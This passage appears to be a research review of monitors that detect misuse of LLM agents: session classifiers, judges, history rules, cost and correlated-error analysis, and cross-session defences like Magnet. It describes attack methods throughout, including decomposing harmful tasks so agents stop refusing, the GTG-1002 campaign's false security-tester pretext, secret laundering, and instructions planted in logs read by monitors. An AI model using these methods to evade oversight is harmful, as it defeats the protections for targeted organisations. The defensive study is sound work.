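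The classifier is an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of 180 small decision trees. It takes 4.6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, including the time to compute the features.

The researchers tested it on 2,400 simulated sessions, half of them attacks. The attacks followed four patterns of two to four turns each, such as reading a sensitive file and then emailing it to an outsider. The detectors gave a verdict after each turn, and a turn counted as adversarial if the session eventually led to harm.

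| Detector | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.4 ms |
| Current turn only | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 43 ms |
| Last three turns | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 43 ms |
| 42 session features | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 4.6 ms |

The two middle detectors use a small language model to turn the text into numbers, which a simple classifier then scores. They are much faster than judges that write out their reasoning, so the speed gap between the 42-feature classifier and those judges would be far larger than the table shows.

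The single-turn detector's F1 of 0.26 seems to contradict the recall of 0.784 that Pramod and colleagues found for a judge of single messages. Much of the difference comes from the threshold. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and with precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.15 it comes to 0.26. Perfect precision with such low recall suggests a very strict threshold. Judged by AUC, which ignores the threshold, the two detectors are much closer, at 0.85 and 0.904.

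The tests also count success differently. Yu and colleagues score every turn, so failing to flag the harmless-looking first turn of an attack counts as a miss. Pramod and colleagues use the highest score in the session, so one revealing message is enough for a detection. Their judge also reads what the agent says it is about to do, whereas the single-turn detector reads the incoming prompt and any outside content.

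The attacks also differ. Yu and colleagues designed their simulated attacks to spread the signal across turns, and they attribute the poor single-turn results to that design. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the requests may look harmless, but the agent's actions often don't look harmless. In 636 of the 1,059 sessions with a labelled window, the agent committed to something harmful before it turned to the final goal. A judge that reads single messages can therefore do well or badly depending on how well the attacker hides each step.

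The simulation also gives the trajectory features an advantage. Yu and colleagues define one kind of unsafe outcome as reading sensitive data and sending data outside, and one of their features measures the distance between those two events. A session-history rule could check for the same pair, as a proposed rule in ChainWatch does. The test didn't include such a rule, so it doesn't show that a trained classifier works better than a written rule. The training and test sessions also came from the same templates, so a new type of attack would probably be harder to catch than those in the test.

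A comparison of the feature groups supports the value of history in this simulation. The trajectory features alone had an F1 of 0.76, against 0.81 for all five groups in the same comparison. Yu and colleagues report that removing the trajectory features did the most damage, which is true of the share of attacks stopped (it fell from 94% to 76%) but not of F1, which fell to 0.68 without the trajectory features and to 0.65 without the session features. Both groups describe earlier turns, so both results support the value of history.

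### What the calls contain and how they look from outside

A monitor of tool calls can use their content or only their metadata. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared the two on RAS-Eval, a dataset with 605 benign and 3,797 attacked sessions. The metadata was the tool's name, a numerical fingerprint of its arguments and the length of the response. A small language model encoded the content by turning the arguments and the response into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.

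The same type of neural network reached an AUC of 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. XGBoost was the best detector in this study, with an AUC of 0.975 on content, a recall of 92.7% and a false-positive rate of 7.1%. It used the average and maximum of the numbers across all calls in the session, which discards their order. In the simulation by Yu and colleagues, by contrast, features of the sequence were among the most useful. The attacks in RAS-Eval change what the calls and replies contain, so a detector of suspicious sequences has little to find.

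Zavrak also found that the AUC for metadata rose from 0.640 to 0.898 when sessions based on the same task appeared in both training and testing, because the classifier could learn which tools belonged to which task. All the AUC figures in the previous paragraph come from tests on new tasks.

Even the content results may be too high. The attacked sessions all came from one model, while the benign ones came from eight, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that model's writing style. On ATBench, a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, XGBoost's AUC was only 0.758.

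The attacks are also a poor match for misuse, since most of them tamper with both the arguments and the replies of tools. The neural network caught 86.9% of those in one test run. It caught 36.8% of the 57 cases where only an argument changed. The forged plumber's invoice would probably look more like these cases, because the main oddity in the payment call is an account number.

Zavrak's detector classifies a session only after the last call, so it can help an auditor find a fraudulent payment the next morning but can't stop it. The classifier by Yu and colleagues and the monitors in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark score a session while it is running, so an operator could use them to block a call.

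### Delay and cost

A language model that rereads the full history after every message becomes expensive in long sessions. If a session has $N$ messages of $\ell$ tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), a one-message judge reads $N\ell$ tokens in total, while a full-history monitor reads

$$\ell + 2\ell + \dots + N\ell = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}\,\ell$$

If messages are of equal length, a monitor that rereads the whole session after every message reads 15.5 times as much text over 30 messages, about the average session length in the main decomposition set, as one that reads each message once. Over 300 messages, it reads about 150 times as much. Monitors that run only on agent messages read less, but the amount they read grows in the same way as sessions get longer.

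Reading the session once at the end takes much less compute. In *MCAIR* (2026), a study of unfaithful answers by agents, a GPT-4o-mini judge used about 1,160 tokens when given only the final answer and 4,960 when given the whole session. The study's judges took one to three seconds. MCAIR's own detector, a small classifier that reads the agent model's internal activations, took less than 0.2 milliseconds once the activations were available, but it requires access to the model's internals.

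Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably improve a monitor. Pramod and colleagues compared four of Chen and colleagues' prompts with and without it. On Qwen3.6, reasoning made the monitor's output 38 to 113 times as long and slightly lowered its AUC on decomposition with all four prompts. On Gemma, it raised the AUC by 0.013 to 0.036, with a similar increase in output.

Reasoning can also break a monitor without producing an error message. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never gave a score. The software recorded the lowest score each time, and the AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, the same as guessing. The researchers suggest checking for this failure by counting how many different scores a monitor produces, which fell here from 303 to 10.

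Smaller models may be a better way to save money. On the main decomposition set, the intent monitor's AUC was 0.963 with the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and 0.941 with the 2-billion-parameter version. The smaller model was much weaker on injection, where the action monitor's AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.814.

Another way is to run a compute-heavy check only when a lighter one finds something. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code first produces a single token that means block or allow, and it reasons at length only if the token means block. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) instead uses rules to decide when a language model should check the agent's actions. Without these rules, the model detected 81.5% of unsafe traces and used 47,800 tokens per run. With rules and a prompt that the researchers had tuned together, it detected 72.8% and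 used 14,600 tokens, and its false-positive rate fell from 11.8% to 5.9%.

The untuned gate detected only 37.0% of unsafe traces and still used 34,000 tokens. The language model can't flag an action that the gate never sends it, so badly chosen rules bring back the gaps that a session monitor is supposed to fill.

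## One staged attack examined by all three methods

The studies so far tested their detectors on different attacks, so their figures don't show how a blocklist, a request judge and a session-history rule would compare on the same attack. The example below applies all three to one attack. The two sessions, the firm and the people in it are invented.

### Six calls and an honest twin

A sales employee wants to give a friend at a rival firm a list of customers whose contracts are about to end. He types six short requests to the office agent, and each one leads to one tool call:

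1. Search the customer database for contracts that end this quarter.
2. Open three of the records to see what they contain.
3. Export 400 matching records to a file.
4. Reformat the file as a spreadsheet of names, phone numbers and end dates.
5. Upload the spreadsheet to the firm's account at a common file-sharing service.
6. Give an outside email address access to the spreadsheet.

In the honest twin, a colleague types the same six requests, but the address in call 6 belongs to a freelancer whom the firm pays to phone customers about renewals. Both are personal addresses at the same large email provider. The firm's data protection officer has approved the freelancer and recorded the approval in a register that sales staff can't edit. When a session starts, the software copies the register into the session's history as approval events.

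The firm's blocklist contains hosts and recipients known to be malicious, and neither the file-sharing service nor either address is on it. The judge receives one request with the call it led to, and its policy is to flag anything that looks harmful. The session-history rule flags a call if

$$\text{share}(r) \wedge \blacklozenge\,\text{export}(\text{customers}) \wedge \neg\blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(r)$$

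The session-history rule flags a call that gives recipient *r* access to a file if the agent exported customer records earlier in the session and no approval names *r*.

| Call | Blocklist, both sessions | Judge, both sessions | Rule, theft | Rule, honest twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Open records | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Export | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
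| 4. Reformat | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 5. Upload | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 6. Share | Pass | Pass | **Flag** | Pass |

The verdicts of the blocklist and the rule follow from their definitions, but the judge's verdicts are assumptions. A stricter judge might flag the export, or the use of a personal address. It would also flag the honest colleague, as Xu's argument implies, because it could not tell from either address who owns it.

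The rule separates the two sessions only because it can use the register. Both sessions make their calls in the same order, so a session monitor that read every message and call but not the register would have to treat them alike.

An allowlist of approved recipients would also correctly stop call 6, but it would stop the employee from sharing a lunch menu with an unlisted address too. The rule lets him share the menu unless he exported customer records earlier in the session. In that case it raises a false alarm, because it doesn't check which file he is sharing.

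### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose call 5 goes to a different file-sharing service, which is on the blocklist because criminals often use it. The blocklist then flags call 5 in both sessions, and the verdicts from the judge and the rule don't change. Blocking the upload stops the theft one call earlier than the rule would, but it also interrupts the colleague's honest work. The attacker or the colleague can then ask for the usual service, which brings back the original case.

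Suppose the employee uses the usual service but adds to his last request that the friend works for a competitor and wants the firm's customers. The judge should flag call 6. The other two detectors don't use the stated purpose, so their verdicts stay the same. If he had given this explanation only in his first request, the judge would have flagged the search and passed the other five calls, because it receives each request without the earlier ones. If the firm only logged the flag, it would still lose the records.

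If the data protection officer approved the freelancer by phone and forgot to update the register, the rule flags call 6 in the colleague's honest session. The rule's false-positive rate therefore depends on how carefully the firm keeps its register. Such an omission doesn't change the result for the theft, because there was no approval to record. But if sales staff could edit the register, the employee could approve his friend, and the rule could then miss the theft.

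Finally, suppose the employee is angry with the firm and has the agent delete the 400 records without uploading anything. The blocklist has no destination to check, and the rule covers only sharing. The judge has the best chance of catching this, since a request to delete 400 customer records looks risky by itself. But it would probably also flag a colleague who deletes 400 duplicates. To tell the two apart, the firm would need a new rule that flags bulk deletion without a recorded approval.

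### What a combination does to the error rates

Each detector flags something the others miss, so the firm might run all three. The effect depends on how it combines their results. Suppose, for illustration, that the blocklist, the judge and the rule catch 20%, 50% and 60% of harmful sessions respectively, and wrongly flag 1%, 5% and 10% of benign ones. Suppose also, for now, that their errors are independent.

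If the firm flags a session when any detector does, it misses only the attacks that all three miss:

$$\text{recall} = 1 - (0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.4) = 0.84$$

The false-positive rate rises in the same way, to $1 - (0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.90)$, or about 15.4%. The next table also shows the rates when at least two detectors have to agree, and the resulting counts for 10,000 sessions, 10 of which are harmful.

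| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful sessions flagged | Benign sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 20% | 1% | 2 | 100 |
| Judge | 50% | 5% | 5 | 500 |
| Rule | 60% | 10% | 6 | 999 |
| Any of the three | 84% | 15.4% | 8.4 | 1,534 |
| At least two | 40% | 0.64% | 4 | 64 |

Acting on a flag from any one method makes sense if the response is mild, such as keeping fuller logs, but no firm could have people investigate 1,534 honest sessions to find eight harmful ones. Requiring flags from two methods makes the reviewers' work manageable but misses more than half of those eight. It would miss the staged theft, because only the session-history rule flags it.

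*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which raises an alarm when either of its two detectors flags a robot failure. In one set of tests, it caught 96% of failures and raised false alarms in 14% of successful runs. Flagging on any verdict is practical because giving the detectors different weights might require recorded failures to set those weights, and the researchers wanted to detect kinds of failure they had never recorded. However the errors are related, the combined false-positive rate can't exceed the sum of the separate rates, which is 16% in the firm's case.

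### Why multiplying miss rates gives the wrong answer

The recall of 84% is less reliable because it comes from multiplying three miss rates. That is correct only if an attack that gets past one detector is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Staged attacks break this assumption because the blocklist and the judge both check calls one at a time, so an attacker who makes each call look ordinary gets past both.

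Suppose half of the attacks on the firm are crude and half are staged, with these illustrative recall rates:

| Attacks | Blocklist | Judge | Rule | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 40% | 90% | 70% | 98.2% |
| Staged | 0% | 10% | 50% | 55.0% |
| All | 20% | 50% | 60% | 76.6% |

Each detector has the same overall recall as before, but together they catch 76.6% of attacks instead of 84%. If attackers learn what works and stage every attack, the figure falls to 55%.

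For two detectors with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, the general formula is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(M_1, M_2)$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ equal 1 when the detector misses and 0 when it doesn't. The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other. Multiplying the miss rates leaves this term out.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) shows how large the term can be, though for failures that researchers deliberately caused, not for misuse. Of 1,002 failures, one detector missed 357 and the other missed 573. Both detectors missed 300 of the same failures, compared with about 204 expected if their misses had been independent.

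The researchers also trained a model to combine the two detectors' scores, and it flagged only 1% of those 300 failures. Its average AUC across eight datasets was 0.826, compared with 0.802 and 0.807 for the separate detectors. But on seven of the eight datasets, it did no better than the better of the two detectors. A combination like this is mainly useful to an operator who doesn't know in advance which detector will suit its traffic.

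Adding more judges of the same kind helps less than the number of judges suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten language-model judges choose the better of two answers and measured how often they made the same mistakes. With $n$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors, the equivalent number of independent judges is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

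The average correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The 3.5 figure measures how much information the votes contain and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Better models had more correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula, the three were worth 1.4 independent judges, even though they come from different companies. In this study, judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more correlated errors among accurate models, but it found that models from the same developer had more similar errors.

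When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three models from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves, so operators have reason to test a combination before paying for it.

All of these judges received the same two answers. Adding a rule that consults a register is probably a better way to avoid shared misses than adding another judge, because the rule uses information that none of the judges have.

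### Agent-Sentry: a classifier, an allowlist and a judge

Detectors can also run in sequence, as AgentBouncer's list and judge do. *Agent-Sentry* arranges three checks this way to stop prompt injection.

A small classifier first estimates the probability that the call is malicious, based on the sequence of calls and where each argument came from. It uses 17 features, such as the share of arguments from untrusted sources. The system allows the call if the estimate is below 0.33 and blocks it if the estimate is 0.66 or more. It checks calls in between against an allowlist of recipients, account numbers and similar values that appeared in earlier honest runs. If a value is new or its source is untrusted, a language-model judge decides whether to allow the call.

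One example shows why Agent-Sentry checks where a value came from as well as the value itself. In some office tasks the user wants to email a woman called Lily, while in others a planted instruction tells the agent to email her. Progent, a competing system based on lists, must either allow her address and let the attack through, or block it and break the legitimate tasks. When the address comes from an untrusted tool result, Agent-Sentry sends the call to the judge, which checks whether the user asked to email her.

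The researchers replayed 3,299 benign runs and 2,081 successful attacks. They kept all rewordings of a task together in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier couldn't score well just by recognising a task.

| Version | Benign runs allowed | Attacks blocked | Added time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, allowlist and judge | 96.4% | 96.8% | 0.07 s |
| Handwritten rules, allowlist and judge | 89.3% | 95.3% | 0.74 s |
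| Judge alone, tuned prompt | 98.0% | 95.4% | 2.40 s |
| Judge alone, untuned prompt | 82.0% | 75.5% | Not reported |

The full system is only about as accurate as a judge with a carefully tuned prompt. Its main advantage is speed, because only 3.1% of decisions reach the judge. It also depends less on the prompt. When the judge worked alone, the share of attacks it blocked differed by 20 percentage points between the tuned and untuned prompts. The untuned prompt was a weak baseline, however, because it included an instruction not to be too paranoid.

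The system did worse on unfamiliar tasks. On runs from AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn, the version with the classifier blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of benign runs. Users in those tests often tell the agent to pay whatever bill is in a file, so the account number in a legitimate payment comes from an untrusted source, as it would in an attack.

The paper's abstract gives better figures for the same two benchmarks, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of benign runs allowed. Those figures come from the handwritten-rule version, which was fitted and tested on the same runs. The researchers did this to match the competing systems, whose policies also draw on the full benchmark. On held-back runs, which give a fairer estimate for new traffic, the rules blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of benign runs.

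None of these results measure misuse, because Agent-Sentry assumes that the user is trustworthy. In the invented theft, the friend's address comes from the employee's message, which the system treats as a trusted source, so it would probably allow the call. The researchers also say that their judge won't reliably block a fake invoice that looks real, so the forged plumber's invoice might get through as well.

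### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

In September 2026, Google was offering selected customers a preview of Agent Anomaly Detection. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, the system first runs a fast statistical scan of all traffic to find unusual sessions, which a language model then reads in full. If a case needs closer examination, a further check goes through the individual tool calls.

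In Google's example, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until the agent has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call causes an error or breaks an explicit policy. The first pass flags the session for its many repeated calls, and the language model identifies the pattern as systematic scraping. The system reports a critical finding with a probability of 95% and suggests limiting the user's access to the tool. A warehouse manager preparing for a stocktake might make the same calls, and the example doesn't show how the system would tell the two apart.

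A session produces a finding only if the first pass selects it and the language model flags it, so the arithmetic resembles that of requiring two detectors to agree. Suppose the first pass selects 60% of harmful sessions and 4% of benign ones, and the language model flags 90% of the harmful sessions it reads and 10% of the benign ones. Recall is then 54%, and the false-positive rate is 0.4%. A better language model could raise recall to 60% at most. These rates are again illustrative, since Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* doesn't give any.

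The first stage would probably not flag the invented theft, because six calls and one export of 400 records are unlikely to stand out in a sales office. The language model would then never read the session. Even if it did, the analysis runs alongside the agent and doesn't delay the call being analyzed. Customers can set their software to block later calls after a serious finding, but by then call 6 might already have given the friend access.

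Google runs this system alongside a threat detector that checks for connections to known malicious addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. Those addresses are a form of destination list. Google (2025) had earlier argued for combining fixed controls with defences based on a model's reasoning.

### A real campaign: GTG-1002

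Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real staged attack. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

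The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from scanning a system to breaking into it.

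Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases but doesn't say how a blocklist, a request judge or a session-history rule would have performed in each. The entries in the next table are therefore inferences from Anthropic's description.

| Phase | Destination list | Request judge | Session-history rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Little to check | A target's name and a claim of authorised testing | Little to check |
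| Mapping systems | Connections to organisations the user may not test | Scans that resemble routine security work | Scans of many systems with no recorded authority |
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | The same connections | Attack code, which authorised testers also write | A break-in after a scan, with no recorded authority |
| Collecting and using passwords | The same connections | Some steps that look harmful alone | A password taken from one system and used on another |
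| Extracting data | The same connections | Requests to copy password data or add a hidden account | A bulk download after a login with a collected password |
| Writing reports | Little to check | A document that lists stolen passwords | Little beyond the earlier events |

A blocklist of malicious hosts would probably have missed most of the attack, because the targets were ordinary organisations. The entries in the blocklist column are instead based on an allowlist of systems that the user has permission to test. A judge would have had clearer evidence in the later phases, but the claim of defensive testing, which persuaded Claude, could explain much of it.

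A real security firm working under contract could make many of the same calls against a client's systems as the campaign did. The difference is the client's permission, which corresponds to the approval register in the invented example. Anthropic could read the operators' claim, but it would have needed the client's confirmation to check it.

The attackers controlled the software around the model, so they had no reason to install a blocklist or a rule. Only Anthropic could have applied such checks to the agent's requests, although the targets could monitor their own networks. The attackers' software also combined results from multiple sessions, so a rule limited to one session could have missed some of the links in the table.

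According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. A rule that counts requests could detect that pace without interpreting the requests, though it would also flag legitimate automated testing. In its report, Anthropic doesn't say which detector caught the attack or how many requests came first, but the detection came too late to prevent some intrusions.

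## Attacks spread over several sessions or accounts

Suppose the sales employee in the invented theft exports the customer records on Monday, ends the session, and shares the file with his friend in a new session on Tuesday. The session-history rule allows the sharing call because the new session has no record of the export. The attackers in the GTG-1002 campaign similarly combined results from separate sessions.

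The rule would work again if the software checked it against everything the user had done:

$$\text{share}(u,r) \wedge \blacklozenge\,\text{export}(u,\text{customers}) \wedge \neg\blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(r)$$

Here *u* is the user, and $\blacklozenge$ now covers that user's earlier sessions as well as the current one.

### What it takes to join sessions

The variable *u* has to refer to the same person every time. An office login meets this requirement fairly well, but on a public service, one person can open several accounts, a team can share one, and a thief can use someone else's.

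To detect these attacks, a firm also has to keep records across sessions and accounts. It could store events such as "exported customer records, Monday" for years because they take up almost no space. A monitor that reads text needs the full messages, which are larger and much more sensitive.

The last requirement is a way to choose which records matter. If the joined rule counts records of any age, an employee who exported customer data for good reasons in March sets off an alarm when she shares a lunch menu in June. If it ignores records more than a month old, it misses a thief who waits five weeks between exporting the data and sharing it. A language model that reads the whole history may miss a handful of relevant lines among thousands of ordinary ones.

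### Agents' refusals when the history is cleared

Splitting a task also makes the agent itself less likely to refuse. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents that work with databases, code repositories, chat and cloud storage. Each task comes from one of 101 handwritten templates that list the steps and the dependencies between them.

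GPT-4o split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average. The agent can carry out each subtask without seeing the earlier ones. For example, a request to add a row to a database is neutral, but becomes suspicious if it names an audit log and a false date. The split puts such details in different subtasks, so no single instruction contains everything that makes the action harmful.

The leading commercial agents refused whole tasks at high rates, but they refused the subtasks far less often and frequently completed the harmful goal. They also made fewer mistakes on the subtasks because these were simpler.

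An outside check on each subtask would probably not help much. Kothamasu and colleagues gave three guard models the subtasks without the parent task or neighbouring steps, and the guards rated about 97% of them benign. If verdicts on different steps were independent, a six-step attack would have about a 17% chance of being flagged at least once.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, kept the parts of an attack the same and changed only their delivery. They ran nine models on two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon, and counted a run as a success if the agents produced at least half the components on a checklist. When one prompt contained every part, 18.7% of runs succeeded. The success rate rose to 26% when the parts arrived one after another in a single conversation, and to 37.4% when each part went to a new agent.

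Isak and Dressman also sorted the failures and found that refusals became less common as the parts moved further apart. That supports their explanation that the agents no longer recognised the goal. Splitting the task made no meaningful difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. The study tested only two goals, so the average increase may differ for other kinds of misuse.

### A buffer for each user

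An early proposal for detecting such attacks came in June 2025 from Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They assume an attacker with two models, a weak one that will answer anything and a strong one that refuses harmful requests. The attacker gets the strong model to answer harmless-looking parts and has the weak one assemble them. The benefit to the attacker is the uplift,

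$$\Delta = r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}}$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with both models and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share the weak model completes by itself. A task that the weak model can already do can't show any uplift, and many older safety tests consist of such tasks.

Brown and colleagues therefore built a pipeline called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. It keeps a question only if weak models usually get it wrong, safety-trained models refuse it, and several strong models without that training agree on the answer. The pipeline kept 50 biology questions out of 4,800 candidates. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of these correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused, and 50.6% under the team's best decomposition attack. The questions are multiple choice, so some of the 50.6% may be lucky guesses. The uplift over the weak model's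 score is a fairer measure than the rise from 1.3%, because the weak model's score was already close to guessing.

Their proposed defence keeps a buffer of each user's past requests and responses and blocks the user once these together provide enough evidence of misuse. They describe it as promising, but it depends on the user keeping the same account. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that an attacker could use several accounts or send different parts of an attack to different companies' models. They describe the buffer as holding the user's last *k* requests, which means it also loses the opening step of an attack once *k* ordinary requests have followed it.

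### Selecting what to remember

Current models can read very long inputs, so a larger buffer might help. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested this with CSTM-Bench, a benchmark released in April 2026. It covers 26 types of attack, each assigned to one of seven agent roles, such as customer support or software deployment. Each role has a short written policy on what the agent may do, which gives the test a fixed standard for violations.

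The benchmark also groups attacks by what happens between sessions. Fragments may accumulate, or separate results may combine into something harmful. In "laundering", a secret value passes through summaries until nothing marks it as secret, so a later session can send it out in what looks like a routine report. The remaining group targets the detector. Each session looks harmless, but when software joins the sessions into one log, the pieces form an instruction to the language model that reads the log.

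One of the two sets of scenarios hides attacks among ordinary messages. For the harder set, a program rewrote the messages to sound milder but kept the details that connect the sessions. Azarafrooz compared three detectors that used the same language model:

- A per-session judge read one session at a time.
- A full-log reader received every message from every session, in order, at the end.
- A memory reader received at most 50 selected messages.

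On the harder set, the judge detected 14 attacks, the full-log reader 13, and the memory reader 19. The judge did this well partly because the rewriting hid only 12 scenarios from a detector that reads one session at a time. The full-log reader did no better than the judge, even though it had all the evidence. The likelier cause is that the model overlooked weak clues spread through a lot of harmless text. Length alone doesn't explain the result, because the logs fitted easily within the model's input limit.

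The memory reader processes messages as they arrive. A ranking program scores each message by how suspicious it is, and the memory keeps the 50 with the highest scores. The language model then looks for an attack among these.

This moves much of the difficulty to the ranking program, which has to pick out useful clues before the rest of the attack has happened. CSTM-Bench accepts any ranking method, and Azarafrooz cautions that the results don't support claims about any particular method. Each set has only 54 scenarios, including the benign ones, and every detector used a Claude model with first-draft prompts. The same person designed the benchmark and the memory reader that did best on it, so an independent test would be valuable.

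### Serving stability

A language model can need a lot of computation to read a memory that changes with every message. When the model processes a prompt, the server can save the intermediate results. If the next prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses those results up to the first difference and recomputes everything after it.

Suppose the memory holds 50 entries of equal length. If a new entry goes in at position 41, the first 40 don't change, so the server can reuse about 80% of the saved work. If the new entry goes in at the top, every other entry moves down and the server has to redo all the work.

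CSTM-Bench measures this with CSR_prefix, the extent to which the start of the memory keeps the same entries in the same order. An operator can compute it continuously without a language model or any labelled attacks. The benchmark combines it with detection in one score:

$$\text{CSTM} = 0.7 \times F_1 + 0.3 \times \text{CSR\_prefix}$$

The $F_1$ here combines precision with the share of attacks that the detector finds before the final harmful action.

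This score is a weighted sum, so strength in one part can make up for weakness in another, although Azarafrooz describes it as non-compensatory. A memory that never changed would detect nothing new but would still score 0.3, and a gain of 0.10 in stability offsets a loss of about 0.04 in $F_1$. An operator would do better to set a minimum level of detection and then compare costs.

### Magnet's inventory of capabilities

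Isak and Dressman object to any memory that has to discard messages. A login page or a piece of code that sends email looks innocent until the same user obtains the other parts of a phishing kit, perhaps weeks later. In their tests, a detector that compressed the history got worse at telling attackers from other users when there were many benign sessions. It also got worse when an attacker filled the history with near-copies, which pushed real stages of the attack out of the memory.

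Magnet, the detector they published in August 2026, keeps a list of what each user has obtained. Experts first write down the components of each harmful goal. After a session, the software marks which components appeared in the agent's responses and tool results, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. It combines these marks over all *m* sessions:

$$I = v_1 \vee v_2 \vee \dots \vee v_m$$

where $v_i$ is the list of marks for session *i* and $\vee$ means "or". A component counts as obtained if it appeared in any session. If $R_T$ is the set of components needed for goal *T*, Magnet flags the user when

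$$\frac{|I \cap R_T|}{|R_T|} \ge \theta$$

for any goal on the list, where $\theta$ is a threshold that the operator chooses.

Suppose a phishing kit has four listed components and the threshold is 75%. In March, a user obtains a form that captures passwords. In April, they obtain code for sending email, and in May, a misleading message template. Magnet flags the user in May, and a reviewer can see which three components caused the flag. Neither a hundred ordinary sessions in between nor repeated requests for the same form would change the result.

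The two projects also disagree about what a detector should read. Azarafrooz favours the incoming prompts. If *G* is the attacker's goal, *P* the prompts, *E* what the agent does and *L* the logs, and each affects only the next, then

$$I(G;P) \ge I(G;E) \ge I(G;L)$$

where $I(X;Y)$ is the amount of information that *Y* carries about *X*. Under that assumption, logs can't reveal more about the goal than the prompts do. Isak and Dressman reply that a user can easily give a prompt an innocent explanation, while it is much harder to disguise a working password form. The inequality doesn't settle this, because it limits how much information is present, not how easily a detector can use it. The full-log reader had every prompt and still missed attacks that the memory reader found.

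Magnet's permanent inventory has a cost for honest users. Suppose 0.5% of an honest web developer's sessions produce a certain listed component, independently of one another. After 200 sessions, the chance that the developer has acquired it is

$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 63\%$$

Over several years, many legitimate developers could build enough components of an attack to be flagged. Isak and Dressman tested three detectors on 336 scenarios, taking the harmless material from public ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. That material probably includes little work by people who build login pages professionally. Ignoring components after a set time would reduce these false alarms, but a patient attacker could wait until earlier components no longer counted.

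Magnet also can't detect a harmful goal that no expert has listed, and it assumes that the attacker always uses the same user ID.

### What each defence keeps

The defences differ in how they group events and in what makes their evidence disappear.

| Defence | Groups events by | What it keeps | How it can lose the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session-history rule | Session | Typed events and counters | The session ends |
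| Buffer of Brown and colleagues | Account | Past requests and responses | Enough later requests push out the old ones |
| Azarafrooz's memory reader | The stream of messages it monitors | The 50 highest-ranked messages | The ranking program underrates an early step |
| Magnet | User ID | Components obtained so far | The attacker changes accounts, or the goal isn't listed |

### When nobody can link the accounts

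*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, a study from August 2026, drops the assumption that the attacker keeps one account. It distinguishes linkable groups from access coalitions. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for instance because they share an account or network route. An access coalition is whoever ends up with the answers. If one attacker uses four accounts that the service can't connect, the requests form four linkable groups, but there is only one access coalition.

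Suppose four new accounts each ask for a different part of a program, and the parts together would make a harmful tool. The accounts may belong to four students with separate projects or to one attacker. If the requests, times and network details are the same in both cases, any detector that uses only those records has to treat the cases alike. Xu made the same argument about single requests, and here it applies to the entire history of a service.

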